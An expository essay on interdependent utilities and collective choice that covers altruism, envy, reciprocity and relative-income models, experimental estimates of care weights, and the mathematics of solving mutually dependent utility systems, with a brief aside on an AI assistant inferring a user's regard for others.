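# Collective Choice When People's Utilities Depend on One Another: Models for Groups of Humans and AI Agents

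## What it means for one person's utility to depend on another's

Economists and game theorists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the person likes better. In most of their models, each person's utility depends only on what happens to that person. But people also give money away, resent a neighbour's promotion, punish those who cheat them and enjoy a friend's good luck. When one person's utility depends on what others receive, or on how well off they are, economists call this interdependent utilities or interdependent preferences. This matters for collective choice because bargaining, voting and cost-benefit analysis all derive a group decision from individual utilities.

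Utility can depend on other people in several senses. A father wants his daughter to be happy, a clerk wants to earn more than his colleagues, and an oil company would change its bid if it saw a rival's survey. A result that holds for the father can fail for the clerk, so we need some definitions from the standard theory to tell these cases apart.

### The standard model

A utility function carries no more information than the preferences it represents. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten, or adding five to each, changes neither their preferences nor their choices. A utility function is also not inherently selfish. Sobel (2005) points out in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* that an "outcome" can be any state of affairs, so selfishness has no definition until the modeller says which part of the outcome belongs to whom. Modellers usually then write the outcome as a list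 of what each person receives, x₁ to xₙ, and assume that person i's utility rises with xᵢ and does not depend on the rest. Most of the trouble with interdependence starts with this extra assumption, which is easy to overlook.

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a utility for each player at every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and an outcome is Pareto optimal if no such change exists. The prisoner's dilemma shows that an equilibrium may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for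 both to defect, although mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement.

Groups that decide together need a rule for turning individual preferences into a choice. Voting rules do this using ballots. Under plurality, the option with the most first-place votes wins, while the Borda count gives options points for their position in each voter's ranking. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning preferences for AI systems, defines a social welfare function as a rule that turns everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group. Economists also use the term for a function that turns everyone's utilities into a single number, most simply their sum, and this is the sense that matters when people talk about adding up welfare. Preferences alone don't determine that sum, because each person's utilities can be rescaled without changing the preferences they represent, so someone has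 to choose a common scale first.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports, usually of how much they value each option, into an outcome and possibly payments. A report is truthful if it matches what the person really wants. In an example from the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, three colleagues choose a day to meet. One of them values Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday at 0, 8 and 10. The other two together value the days at 14, 11 and 6. Tuesday has the highest total, 19. But if the rule is only to pick the day with the highest reported total, the first colleague can gain by lying. If she claims that Tuesday is worth only 2 to her, Wednesday wins with 16 and she gets 10 instead of 8.

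The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, removes that reward with a payment. It selects the option with the highest reported total and charges each person the loss that their report causes the others:

payment by i = (the best total the others could have had without i) − (the others' total at the chosen option)

Without the first colleague, the other two would have met on Monday, which is worth 14 to them. If she reports honestly, the group meets on Tuesday, which is worth 11 to the other two, so she pays 14 − 11 = 3 and is left with 8 − 3 = 5. If she lies and gets Wednesday, which is worth 6 to them, she pays 14 − 6 = 8 and is left with only 2. Under VCG, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each person whatever the others report. The textbook states this guarantee on the condition that people care only about their own utility, and not about other people's utilities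 or payments. Without that condition, the guarantee can fail.

### Five kinds of dependence

The standard model can already explain some behaviour that looks like concern for others. A supplier who treats a customer well to keep the account is maximizing his own income over a longer period. Sobel calls this instrumental reciprocity and distinguishes it from intrinsic reciprocity, in which people return kindness or unkindness even when they gain nothing by doing so. The concern is intrinsic in four of the five kinds of dependence described below, while the fifth may involve no concern for others.

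Write fᵢ for person i's base utility, which is what i gets from an outcome leaving aside any regard for others, and uᵢ for i's full utility, which includes that regard. **Outcome-based regard** is caring about what others receive:

uᵢ = fᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The sum runs over everyone except i. The care weight wᵢⱼ is the number by which i multiplies what j receives. It is positive for altruism and negative for envy or spite. If a person's base utility is her own money and she puts a weight of 0.5 on a stranger's money, she will give up a dollar when the stranger gains more than two. The weight can vary. In a form that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, which Sobel reviews, it is positive towards people poorer than oneself and negative towards richer people, so the person dislikes inequality in either direction.

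This kind of regard drops the assumption of self-interest but keeps most of the other standard assumptions. Utility is still a function of the outcome, and modellers can look for equilibria in the usual way. They must also decide whom each person cares about. Sobel finds the usual choice a little arbitrary, because it assumes that experimental subjects care about the other subjects in the room but not about the experimenter, whose money they are dividing.

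**Utility-based regard** is caring about how well off others are by their own lights. In the formula a single letter changes:

uᵢ = fᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ uⱼ

Suppose a woman's brother is choosing between a well-paid job he would hate and a badly paid one he would love. She hopes he takes the first if she cares about his income, but the second if she cares about his utility. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) study a strict and general version of the second kind of concern, in which a player's utility depends on her own action and on the others' utilities, and the others' actions affect her only by changing those utilities. They do not claim that all concern for others works this way, since people may well envy a neighbour's wealth rather than his enjoyment of it.

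When people's utilities depend on one another, we can no longer assume that each person's utility can be written down separately. If Ben's utility depends on Ana's and Ana's depends on Ben's, we have to solve for both together, and some systems of this sort have no solution or more than one. A milder version avoids this circularity by letting people weigh each other's base utilities. Person i's utility is then uᵢ = fᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ fⱼ, where fⱼ is person j's base utility and wᵢⱼ is the weight i gives it. Ray and Vohra trace this type of approach to Paul Samuelson, who distinguished a "first-level" utility from private consumption and a "final" utility built from everyone's first-level utilities.

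In all of these formulas, a care weight has meaning only once both people's utility scales are fixed. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten changes nothing about her, but Ben's care weight on her must then fall from 0.5 to 0.05 to keep his preferences the same.

**Positional regard** is caring about one's standing compared with others. Sobel gives a formula, from work by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, in which utility depends on a person's own income and on that person's share of the total:

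uᵢ = g(xᵢ, xᵢ / Σ xⱼ)

This time the sum includes i. For a person who wants to be ahead, g rises with their share of total income. Doubling everyone's income leaves that share unchanged. This departs from the standard assumption that people care about the absolute amount they receive, which implies that general prosperity can give everyone more of what they want. Caring about one's share is a special case of caring about what others receive, because the share is computed from everybody's income. It deserves its own name because shares add up to one, so a person can improve their position only at someone else's expense.

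Income shares can be observed, but status in the everyday sense is harder to measure. Sobel is sceptical of a well-known attempt to model it by Gertrud Fremling and Richard Posner, in which conspicuous spending raises status in some situations and conspicuous thrift raises it in others. He suspects that a status variable this flexible could fit any observation.

**Regard that responds to intentions** has a care weight that changes with how the other person behaves. Sobel's example is an executive who, after losing his job, destroys company files even though doing so also hurts him. If he simply dislikes his former boss having money, he should do less damage when the dismissal has already cost her a good deal. If he is retaliating for an insult, he should do less damage when he believes she had no choice. Experiments with the ultimatum game support the second motive. In this game, one player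 proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts the proposal or leaves both with nothing. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that responders are more likely to reject the same 80–20 split when the proposer could have offered 50–50 than when the only alternative was 20–80.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gave the first specific model of this for games. In his formula,

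uᵢ = xᵢ + Kⱼ × (1 + kᵢ)

xᵢ is i's material payoff, Kⱼ is how kind i believes j is being, and kᵢ is how kind i is being to j. To measure i's kindness, take the payoffs that i could have given j, given what i expects j to do. Find the midpoint between the highest and the lowest of those that come from Pareto-efficient choices. Kindness is the distance of j's actual payoff above or below that midpoint, divided by the whole range from j's worst possible payoff to j's best. It runs from −1 to ½. When Kⱼ is negative, i gains by being unkind in return.

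Rabin argues that a fixed care weight cannot explain why people in the prisoner's dilemma often cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. With the payoffs given earlier, a player who puts a constant weight w on the other's payoff cooperates with a cooperator if 4 + 4w is at least 6, so w must be at least 0.5. The same player cooperates with a defector if 6w is at least 1 + w, which is true for any w above 0.2. So an unconditional altruist who is generous enough to cooperate with a cooperator will also cooperate with a defector.

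A second argument challenges a deeper assumption, that people have preferences over outcomes regardless of how those outcomes came about. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other boxing. The opera lover expects his partner to go to boxing. If he thinks she expects him there too, he has no grievance and goes along. If he thinks she expects him at the opera and is going to boxing anyway, he sees this as hostile and may go to the opera out of spite. Her action is the same in both cases but his preference can reverse, so payoffs that depend only on actions cannot represent his preferences. One can keep the assumption by including the whole game and everyone's expectations in the description of the outcome, but Sobel judges this logically possible and hardly useful.

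**Interdependent values**, the last kind, come from auction theory and concern information. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, in *Optimal and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design with Interdependent Values*, give a simple formula for what an item is worth to bidder i:

vᵢ = sᵢ + β Σ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is i's private information, which auction theorists call a signal, the sum runs over the other bidders, and β lies between 0 and 1. A painting is worth something to me because I like it, and more because others like it and I may want to sell it one day. In an auction of drilling rights, each company has its own survey of the same oil field and would revise its estimate if it saw the others' surveys. None of these bidders needs to care how the others fare.

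When one person's utility depends on another's, the assumption of private values fails. Milgrom (2012), in *Interdependence of Types and Values*, defines private values as the case where a player's value for any outcome depends only on that player's own type, roughly what the player privately knows and wants. This is a strong assumption even for selfish bidders. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, observes that most real auctions mix private and common components.

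With interdependent values, we also need to distinguish between standards of truthfulness. If my value depends on your signal and you misreport it, the mechanism may sell me something for more than it is worth to me, and then my own honest report was a mistake. Dominant-strategy truthfulness, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others report, is therefore a demanding standard. Ex post implementation requires honesty to be best for each person whatever the others' private information is, provided they are honest too. Bayesian implementation is weaker still, since honesty has to be best only on average, given one's beliefs about what the others know. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prefer ex post implementation, partly because bidders don't need to know how likely the various signals are, and nobody regrets an honest report once all the signals are revealed.

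### A park, a workshop and an assistant

Ana, Ben and Chloe are going to spend a Saturday together, either at a park or at a workshop. On a common scale, their base utilities are these:

| | Park | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 |
| Chloe | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |

The workshop's total is one point higher than the park's. This result depends on the common scale, because doubling Ana's numbers would make the park win by 14 to 9 without changing her preferences. The table also leaves out Ben's fondness for Ana. He may put a care weight of 0.5 on her.

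Suppose Ben has an AI assistant negotiate the plan for him. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected that machine agents would often act for particular people while affecting others, and concluded that researchers would have to work out how machines can adequately understand human preferences. Ben's assistant has to understand, among other things, what Ben wants for Ana. If he doesn't tell it, it has to infer this from his behaviour. The Stanford chapter lists habit, fatigue and strategic behaviour among the reasons why choices can fail to reveal preferences. Concern for others adds another difficulty, because Ben's choices reflect his full utility, not his base utility. If he has often gone to the park with Ana, the assistant cannot tell from that alone whether he likes parks or likes to see her happy. On a Saturday when Ana stays at home, he would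 prefer the park if he likes parks, but the workshop if he only went to see her happy.

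## How much people care about others' outcomes, and how it is measured

Ben's care weight of 0.5 on Ana was only an illustration. Economists estimate real care weights mostly by watching people divide money with strangers. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum and the other must accept the split, whereas the responder in an ultimatum game can reject it. If people cared only about their own money, dictators would keep all of it and responders would accept any positive offer. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that 64% of dictators gave something, and that dictators gave 28% of the money on average. In ultimatum games, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen, proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

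### What each model predicts

The simplest model puts a fixed care weight w on the other person's money. A dictator who has $10 and gives away g dollars then has a utility of (10 − g) + wg. Each dollar she gives changes her utility by w − 1, so she gives nothing if w is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. In the ultimatum game, a responder offered $2 of the $10 gets a utility of 2 + 8w if she accepts and zero if she refuses, so she refuses only if w is below −0.25. With that weight, she would give nothing as a dictator. A fixed weight therefore can't describe a person who refuses $2 as a responder but gives money away as a dictator.

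Fehr and Schmidt's model lets the weight change sign. For two people,

uᵢ = xᵢ − α max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here α is the utility person i loses for each dollar they are behind, and β is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β and that β lies between 0 and 1. Rearranging the formula gives a care weight of −α/(1 + α) towards someone richer and β/(1 − β) towards someone poorer.

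Now suppose the proposer offers $2 and keeps $8. A responder who accepts has $2 but is $6 behind, so her utility is 2 − 6α. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore refuses if α is above one third. With α = 0.5, accepting would give her a utility of −1. By the same calculation, the lowest offer she will accept is 10α/(1 + 2α) dollars.

To match earlier ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4 (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*). When splitting $10, the lowest offers these four groups accept are $0, $2.50, $3.33 and $4.44. A selfish proposer who knows the shares but not which type of responder he faces expects to make $4.50 if he offers $2.50, which 60% accept, $6.00 if he offers $3.33, which 90% accept, and $5.56 if he offers $4.44, which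 everyone accepts. He therefore offers a third of the money even though he doesn't care about the responder, so ultimatum offers alone are weak evidence of how much proposers care.

The dictator game removes the fear of rejection as a motive for giving, since the recipient can't refuse. While the dictator has more than the recipient, each dollar she gives away narrows the gap by two, so she shares equally if β is above 0.5 and keeps everything if it is below. Fehr and Schmidt's calibration puts 40% of people above 0.5, which implies an average gift of 20% of the money. Real dictators give more on average, and many give amounts between nothing and half, which the model doesn't allow. Some later versions add the square of the gap to the formula to allow such gifts.

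Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) wrote a more general form:

uᵢ = (1 − λ)xᵢ + λxⱼ

The value of λ depends on whether i is ahead or behind, and it drops if j has behaved badly. In the version they favour, λ is positive in both positions but larger when ahead, so people will help even someone richer if it costs them little. The corresponding care weight is λ/(1 − λ). A dictator whose λ is above 0.5 when ahead and below 0.5 when behind shares equally, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. But the responder will accept $2 unless the offer offends her enough to push λ below −1/3, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's responder would refuse the same $2 even from a proposer who had no other choice. In the experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, rejections depended on what else the proposer could have offered, which is evidence against the view that people care only about the gap.

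Models with reciprocity alone have the opposite problem. In Rabin's 1993 model, the dictator responds to the receiver's kindness, but a receiver with no choices can't be kind or unkind, so the dictator keeps everything. Responders can punish an unkind offer, but the kindness term can change by at most 1.5 units of utility, so they stop punishing once refusing would reduce their material utility by more than that.

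David Levine (1998) gives each person an altruism coefficient a between −1 and 1, and makes the care weight

wᵢⱼ = (aᵢ + r aⱼ) / (1 + r)

where r, between 0 and 1, is how much i's regard depends on j's own altruism. A low offer is now informative. If a responder has a coefficient of 0 and r is 0.5, she refuses $2 once the offer convinces her that the proposer's coefficient is below −0.75. Levine's weights always stay below 1, however, so his dictators give nothing either. To explain both games we need some concern for how the money ends up divided and probably some reciprocity as well.

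### Estimates from experiments

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, they estimated an average α of 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and an average β of 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). These averages correspond to care weights of about −0.32 towards someone richer and 0.49 towards someone poorer. The average person would therefore pay up to 32 cents to take a dollar from a richer person and up to 49 cents to give a dollar to a poorer one.

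I would not rely on the first of those numbers. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, and the results depend heavily on the task. In games where the other player also acts, the unweighted mean is 0.63. When subjects only choose between divisions of money, it is 0.12, and the median is slightly below zero. A responder with an α of 0.63 would refuse anything under $2.79 out of $10, but with an α of 0.12 she would accept a dollar. Nunnari and Pozzi think the estimates from games reflect reciprocity as well as dislike of inequality, which would explain the gap. If so, the lower figure better describes how people feel about someone who has done nothing to them.

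People in the same group may also want opposite things, which an average doesn't show. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, sorted students in Zurich into types. They gave 174 students the same 117 choices in two sessions three months apart, and dropped 14 whose answers were too inconsistent to use. In 39 of the choices, the student picked one of two divisions of points between herself and a stranger. The number of points she had to give up to change the stranger's share varied. The other 78 choices added an earlier move by the stranger. For example, the stranger could have taken 530 points and left the student 550, but let her choose between 1,050 for herself and 270 for the stranger, or 690 for herself and 390 for the stranger. The student is better off either way, so the stranger has been kind. If she picks the second option more often than when the stranger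 hasn't moved first, the difference measures how much she rewards kindness.

Three types fitted the data best. The care weights below come from the first session:

| Type | Share of students | Care weight when ahead | Care weight when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | close to 0 | −0.30 |

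The last number differs from the published one. Bruhin and colleagues write that this group would pay 78 cents to cut a richer person's payoff by a dollar. But the estimate behind that figure corresponds to a λ of −0.437, which in their utility function gives 0.437/1.437, or about 30 cents.

Reciprocity mattered less than these weights. An average student who was ahead would pay 33 cents to give the stranger a dollar, and at most 50 cents if the stranger had been kind first.

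Students may not be typical. In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) studied 1,731 adults broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Each adult chose from 12 menus, each listing seven ways to divide money with a stranger. On some menus they could pay to raise the stranger's payoff, and on others they could pay to lower it. An algorithm grouped people who made similar choices, without assuming any utility function. In each of four data sets, the largest group (45–54%) mostly equalized payoffs, even when this meant paying to make the stranger poorer. A second group (30–42%) paid to help but not to harm, and a third (10–24%) mostly chose whatever earned them the most money.

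The Zurich study found no inequality-averse group. *The Missing Type* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) compared a student sample with a representative one and also found no such group among the students, who were either altruistic or selfish. About three quarters of the studies in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis used students, so its averages may understate how much non-students dislike inequality. Unlike the student sample in *The Missing Type*, the Zurich sample also had no selfish group, perhaps because the study's choices were designed to detect very small weights. Someone with a weight of 0.07 will help a stranger when it costs almost nothing, but will look selfish when helping costs more.

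### Relative income

We can learn little about positional regard from these experiments, because people mostly compare themselves with neighbours and colleagues. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, staff and faculty at Harvard's School of Public Health. They asked respondents whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the first option, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. With a fixed care weight on others' average income, someone would choose this only if the weight were below −0.29. Far fewer respondents would accept less vacation time in order to have more than others. But the choices were hypothetical, which made giving up income easier than it would be in real life.

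Erzo Luttmer (2005) used actual incomes, matching an American survey that followed the same people over time with average earnings in their areas. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more reported being less happy, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount. The difference was larger for people who socialized more with their neighbours. People in rich areas might also differ in other ways, or mean something different by "happy", but Luttmer checked both possibilities and concluded that neither explained the result.

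Perez-Truglia (2020) studied what happened after Norwegian tax records became easy to search online in 2001, which let anyone look up what a neighbour earned. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. This is good evidence that standing affects well-being, but it doesn't show that people care about rank for its own sake, because they may have been responding to how others treated them once their income was public.

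### How far the numbers carry

Over three months, the Zurich students' average weights when ahead and when behind barely changed, but their willingness to reward kindness fell significantly. In Switzerland, Fehr and colleagues surveyed 467 of their subjects in both 2017 and 2020. The inequality-averse share went from 48% to 45%, the altruistic share from 42% to 39% and the selfish share from 10% to 16%. These shares are fairly stable, but individuals could still have switched types.

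The types also predict new choices quite well. Given only a person's type, Fehr and colleagues' model predicted the exact option chosen in 67–73% of new money divisions, where random guessing among seven options would be right 14% of the time. Fitting a separate utility function to each person did no better, and a standard machine-learning method was right only 28–33% of the time. But these tests still involved dividing money with a stranger. When Bruhin and colleagues applied their types to a different game, in which a player can repay someone who trusted them, the students averse to being behind repaid trust at moderate cost, although the model predicted they never would.

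Results also change with how the experimenter describes or sets up the task. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that dictators leave significantly more to the other person when the two share a loss than when they share a gain. John List (2007) let some dictators either give money or take a dollar from the other person. About half as many gave anything as when dictators could only give, although the same gifts were available. If dictators cared only about final amounts, adding an option they don't want should make no difference. Some of them seem to give because keeping everything looks bad, and it looks less bad when they could have taken more.

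Outside the laboratory the link is weaker. According to *Do risk time and social preferences predict sustainable behavior* (2026), also a meta-analysis, people who care more about others in experiments behave somewhat better towards the environment, and the effect is stronger when the experiment refers to real-world impacts or takes place in the field. I think a measured weight is reasonable evidence about how someone will treat a stranger in a similar situation. Using it for Ben and Ana, who know each other and are choosing how to spend a Saturday, would be a mistake.

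### Money, welfare or the pleasure of giving

Almost all of these experiments pay in money, and almost everyone wants more money. So when a dictator gives, we can't tell whether she cares about what the recipient gets or about how well off the recipient is by the recipient's own standards. These motives can lead to different choices when the donor and the recipient disagree about what is good for the recipient. Fredric Jacobsson, Magnus Johannesson and Lars Borgquist (2007) asked people to donate to smokers with diabetes, and found that they gave more in nicotine patches than in cash. A smoker who wants patches can buy them with cash, so a donor who went by the smoker's own preferences would have no reason to favour patches. These donors seem to have cared about the smokers' health regardless of what the smokers wanted.

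Some donors may not care about the recipient at all and simply enjoy giving, which James Andreoni called warm glow. Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) tested this by fixing the total that a charity would receive. For every dollar a subject gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so the gift couldn't help the charity. 57% of subjects still gave, and the average gift was about 20% of their money. If we attribute all giving to care for the recipient, we will overestimate the care weight. The difference also matters for group decisions. If Ben cares about Ana, he is glad when Chloe persuades everyone to go to the park, but he gains nothing from it if he only enjoys giving way to Ana himself.

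Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, define altruism by how a person responds to what others want, without using utility numbers. They describe a parent by a rule that turns the child's preferences into the preferences the parent acts on. The parent's core preferences are those she follows whenever the child is indifferent. One parent is more altruistic than another if, ties aside, the child always likes her choices at least as much as the other's, whatever the child's preferences and whatever the options. A parent is altruistic if she is more altruistic than someone who has the same core preferences and always follows them. They prove that this is equivalent to a Pareto condition, under which she does what both favour whenever her core preferences and the child's agree.

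Suppose Ben is altruistic and his core preference is for the workshop. He may choose either option as long as Ana prefers the park, but he must choose the workshop if she starts to prefer it too.

The reason for avoiding utility numbers is that an arbitrary choice of scale can change the result. Suppose a parent gets 1 from option B and 0 from option A, and adds her child's utility to her own. The child prefers A. We could write the child's utilities as 0 for A and −½ for B, or as 0 and −2, since both describe the same preference. With the first pair, the parent's total is ½ for B and 0 for A, so she chooses B. With the second, her total for B falls to −1, so she chooses A.

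To apply the definition, we need to see the same person deal with people who want different things. In a standard dictator game, we see only how she treats someone who wants more money. Dziewulski and Woźny also leave out reciprocity and inequality aversion, because in their setting the parent affects the child but not the other way round. The definition only ranks people, so it doesn't measure how much more altruistic one person is than another, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. This partial ranking is enough to decide whether Ben is an altruist, but a group that wants to add up everyone's welfare still has to put numbers on a common scale.

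## Solving a system of utilities that refer to one another

Even when utilities are on a common scale, we have to solve for Ana's and Ben's together if each cares about the other's full utility. This works when people care about one another moderately. When they care too much, the equations may have no solution, infinitely many solutions, or a single solution that makes no sense.

### Two people

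Let f be Ana's base utility and g Ben's. Let a be Ana's care weight on Ben, and b his care weight on her. Their full utilities must satisfy both of these equations:

u₁ = f + a u₂

u₂ = g + b u₁

Substituting the second into the first gives u₁ = f + ag + ab u₁. Unless ab is exactly 1, we can collect the u₁ terms and divide:

U₁ = (f + ag) / (1 − ab)

U₂ = (g + bf) / (1 − ab)

The capital letters stand for the solved utilities, which depend only on base utilities and weights. The denominator arises because each person's utility affects the other's. When Ana's base utility rises by one unit, her utility first rises by one unit, which raises Ben's by b, which raises Ana's by a further ab, then by (ab)², and so on. If ab lies between −1 and 1, the increases in Ana's utility, 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, add up to 1/(1 − ab).

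For the Saturday outing, Ana's base utilities were 6 for the park and 0 for the workshop, and Ben's were 2 and 4. Ben's weight on Ana is still 0.5, and Ana's weight on Ben is 0.4. Then ab is 0.2, so we divide by 1 − ab = 0.8. The park gives Ana 8.5 and Ben 6.25, while the workshop gives them 2 and 5, so both prefer the park. The park utilities are consistent with each other, since 6 + 0.4 × 6.25 = 8.5 and 2 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 6.25.

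Avery and Briar are a couple who get nothing from an outcome directly, and each puts a weight of 1 on the other's full utility. Their equations reduce to u₁ = u₂, which is true whether both are at 3 or both are at −100. If each also gets one unit of base utility, then each must be one unit better off than the other, which is impossible. Ray and Vohra take this second example from the economist David Pearce. In both cases ab is 1, so using the formula would mean dividing by zero.

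If both weights rise to 1.2 and both base utilities stay at 1, the formula gives each person a utility of 2.2/(1 − 1.44), or −5. Two people who are fond of each other, and who each have something good, come out miserable. If Ana's base utility rises to 2, their utilities fall further, to about −7.3 for her and −7.7 for him. The value −5 satisfies the equations, since 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5, but no process of adjustment would lead there. If both start at 1 and keep responding to each other, their utilities rise to 2.2, then 3.64, then 5.37, and continue rising without limit. Pearce described the same kind of spiral with weights of 2 and called it instability.

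Strong mutual hatred causes the same problem. Ray and Vohra give the example of Hatfield and McCoy, who each enjoy whiskey and put a weight of −2 on the other's utility. According to the formula, each man is better off when he drinks less and his enemy drinks more.

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, rule out these spirals by making each person divide a total weight of 1 between their own base utility and the other's full utility. If both split it evenly, each person's solved utility is two thirds of their own base utility plus one third of the other's. A pair is left unsolved only if neither person puts any weight on their own base utility, as with Avery and Briar. Two people who take account of each other in this way can still prefer different options. With even splits, an option that adds 3 to Ana's base utility and takes 2 from Ben's raises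 her solved utility by 4/3 and lowers his by 1/3.

### Larger groups

For more than two people, we put the care weights in a matrix J. Row i holds person i's weights on everyone else, with a zero in i's own column. If f now stands for the list of everyone's base utilities and u for the list of their full utilities, the whole system is

u = f + Ju

Subtracting Ju from both sides gives (I − J)u = f, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If I − J has an inverse, the solution is

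u = (I − J)⁻¹f

Each entry of the inverse is the amount by which one person's full utility rises when another's base utility rises by one unit, including all effects that pass through other people. Suppose Chloe puts 0.4 on Ben's full utility and nothing on Ana's, and neither of them cares about her. One more unit of base utility for Ana adds 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 to Ben's full utility, and so 0.25 to Chloe's. As Simon and colleagues point out, a person's utility can therefore depend on someone she has nothing to do with. Chloe's weight on Ben could be any size without upsetting the system, because only weights that form a loop can do that, and nobody puts weight on Chloe's utility.

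Larger groups have more loops, so the weights must be smaller. If n people all put the same weight w on one another, the system breaks down when (n − 1)w reaches 1. A weight of 0.5 works between two friends but not among three. In a group of 101, w must stay below 0.01. The strongly altruistic students in the Zurich experiment put a weight of 0.86 on the money of a stranger who had less. If three people all put that much weight on one another's full utility, the system would break down, so we can't measure care one pair at a time and apply the result to a whole group.

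Simon and colleagues also consider people who care about their group as a single entity, such as volunteers choosing their next campaign. The group's success depends partly on how happy its members are, so there is still a loop. To check that it doesn't spiral, we multiply each member's weight on the group by the group's weight on that member, and check that the products add up to less than 1. If ten volunteers each put 0.5 on the group, and the group weights them equally, its weight on each of them must be below 0.2. This is easier than checking a full matrix, but it applies only if members care about each other solely through the group.

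### Harmless and harmful changes of scale

If we rescale Ana's utilities, we also have to adjust Ben's care weight on her, or his preferences change. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) identifies which transformations of a whole system leave everyone's preferences over allocations (lists of what each person consumes) unchanged.

In the linear case, for example, if we multiply Ana's utilities by c₁ and Ben's by c₂, both positive, we must also change her weight on him to a × c₁/c₂ and his weight on her to b × c₂/c₁. The solved utilities then change scale, but nobody's ranking of allocations changes. Rankings also stay the same if we replace Ana's utility with any increasing function of it, including a nonlinear one, provided that everyone who cares about her undoes the change before using her utility.

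The product ab stays the same under any change of units, because c₁ and c₂ cancel, so it is a better guide to trouble than either weight alone. Suppose Ana puts a weight of 2 on Ben's utility and he puts 0.25 on hers. Dividing all her utilities by 3 changes the weights to 2/3 and 3/4 but leaves both people's preferences the same, so a weight of 2 isn't necessarily excessive.

### Conditions for a sensible solution

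Economists have excluded the bad cases by imposing various conditions on the matrix I − J. The table lists four, from strictest to loosest, and shows how each applies to two pairs of weights.

| Condition | With two people | a = b = 1.2 | a = 3, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant diagonal | ab between −1 and 1 | fails | fails |
| Spectral radius below 1 | ab between −1 and 1 | fails | fails |
| P-matrix | ab below 1 | fails | holds |
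| Non-zero determinant | ab not equal to 1 | holds | holds |

I − J has a **dominant diagonal** if we can choose units in which each person's care weights, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1. In those units, when the utilities of the people someone cares about change, that person's own utility changes in response by less than the largest of those changes, so the effects shrink with each round. Bergstrom uses this theory for benevolent people and extends it to infinitely many of them, as when each generation cares about the next. Suppose each generation's utility is its base utility plus half of its children's utility. If every base utility is 1, then every generation can have a utility of 2. But the equations still hold if we add 1 to the first generation's utility, 2 to the second's, 4 to the third's and so on. Economists therefore ask for a single bounded solution, meaning one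 whose utilities stay within some fixed limit, and here only the first solution is bounded.

The **spectral radius** of J is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the factors by which J stretches or shrinks certain combinations of utilities. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, illustrate it with people who slightly misjudge how well off the others are, work out their own utilities from those judgements, then look at one another again and repeat. The errors die out if the spectral radius is below 1, but even tiny errors usually grow if it is above 1. Heifetz and colleagues require it to be below 1 for the whole group and for every subgroup when everyone else's utility is held fixed.

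With three or more people, requiring a spectral radius below 1 is less strict than requiring a dominant diagonal, because indirect effects through positive and negative weights can cancel. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each put a weight of 0.6 on each of the others' utilities, except that Chloe puts −0.6 on Ana's. Ignoring the minus sign, each person's weights add up to 1.2. No choice of units for their utilities brings all three totals below 1, but the spectral radius is only 0.6.

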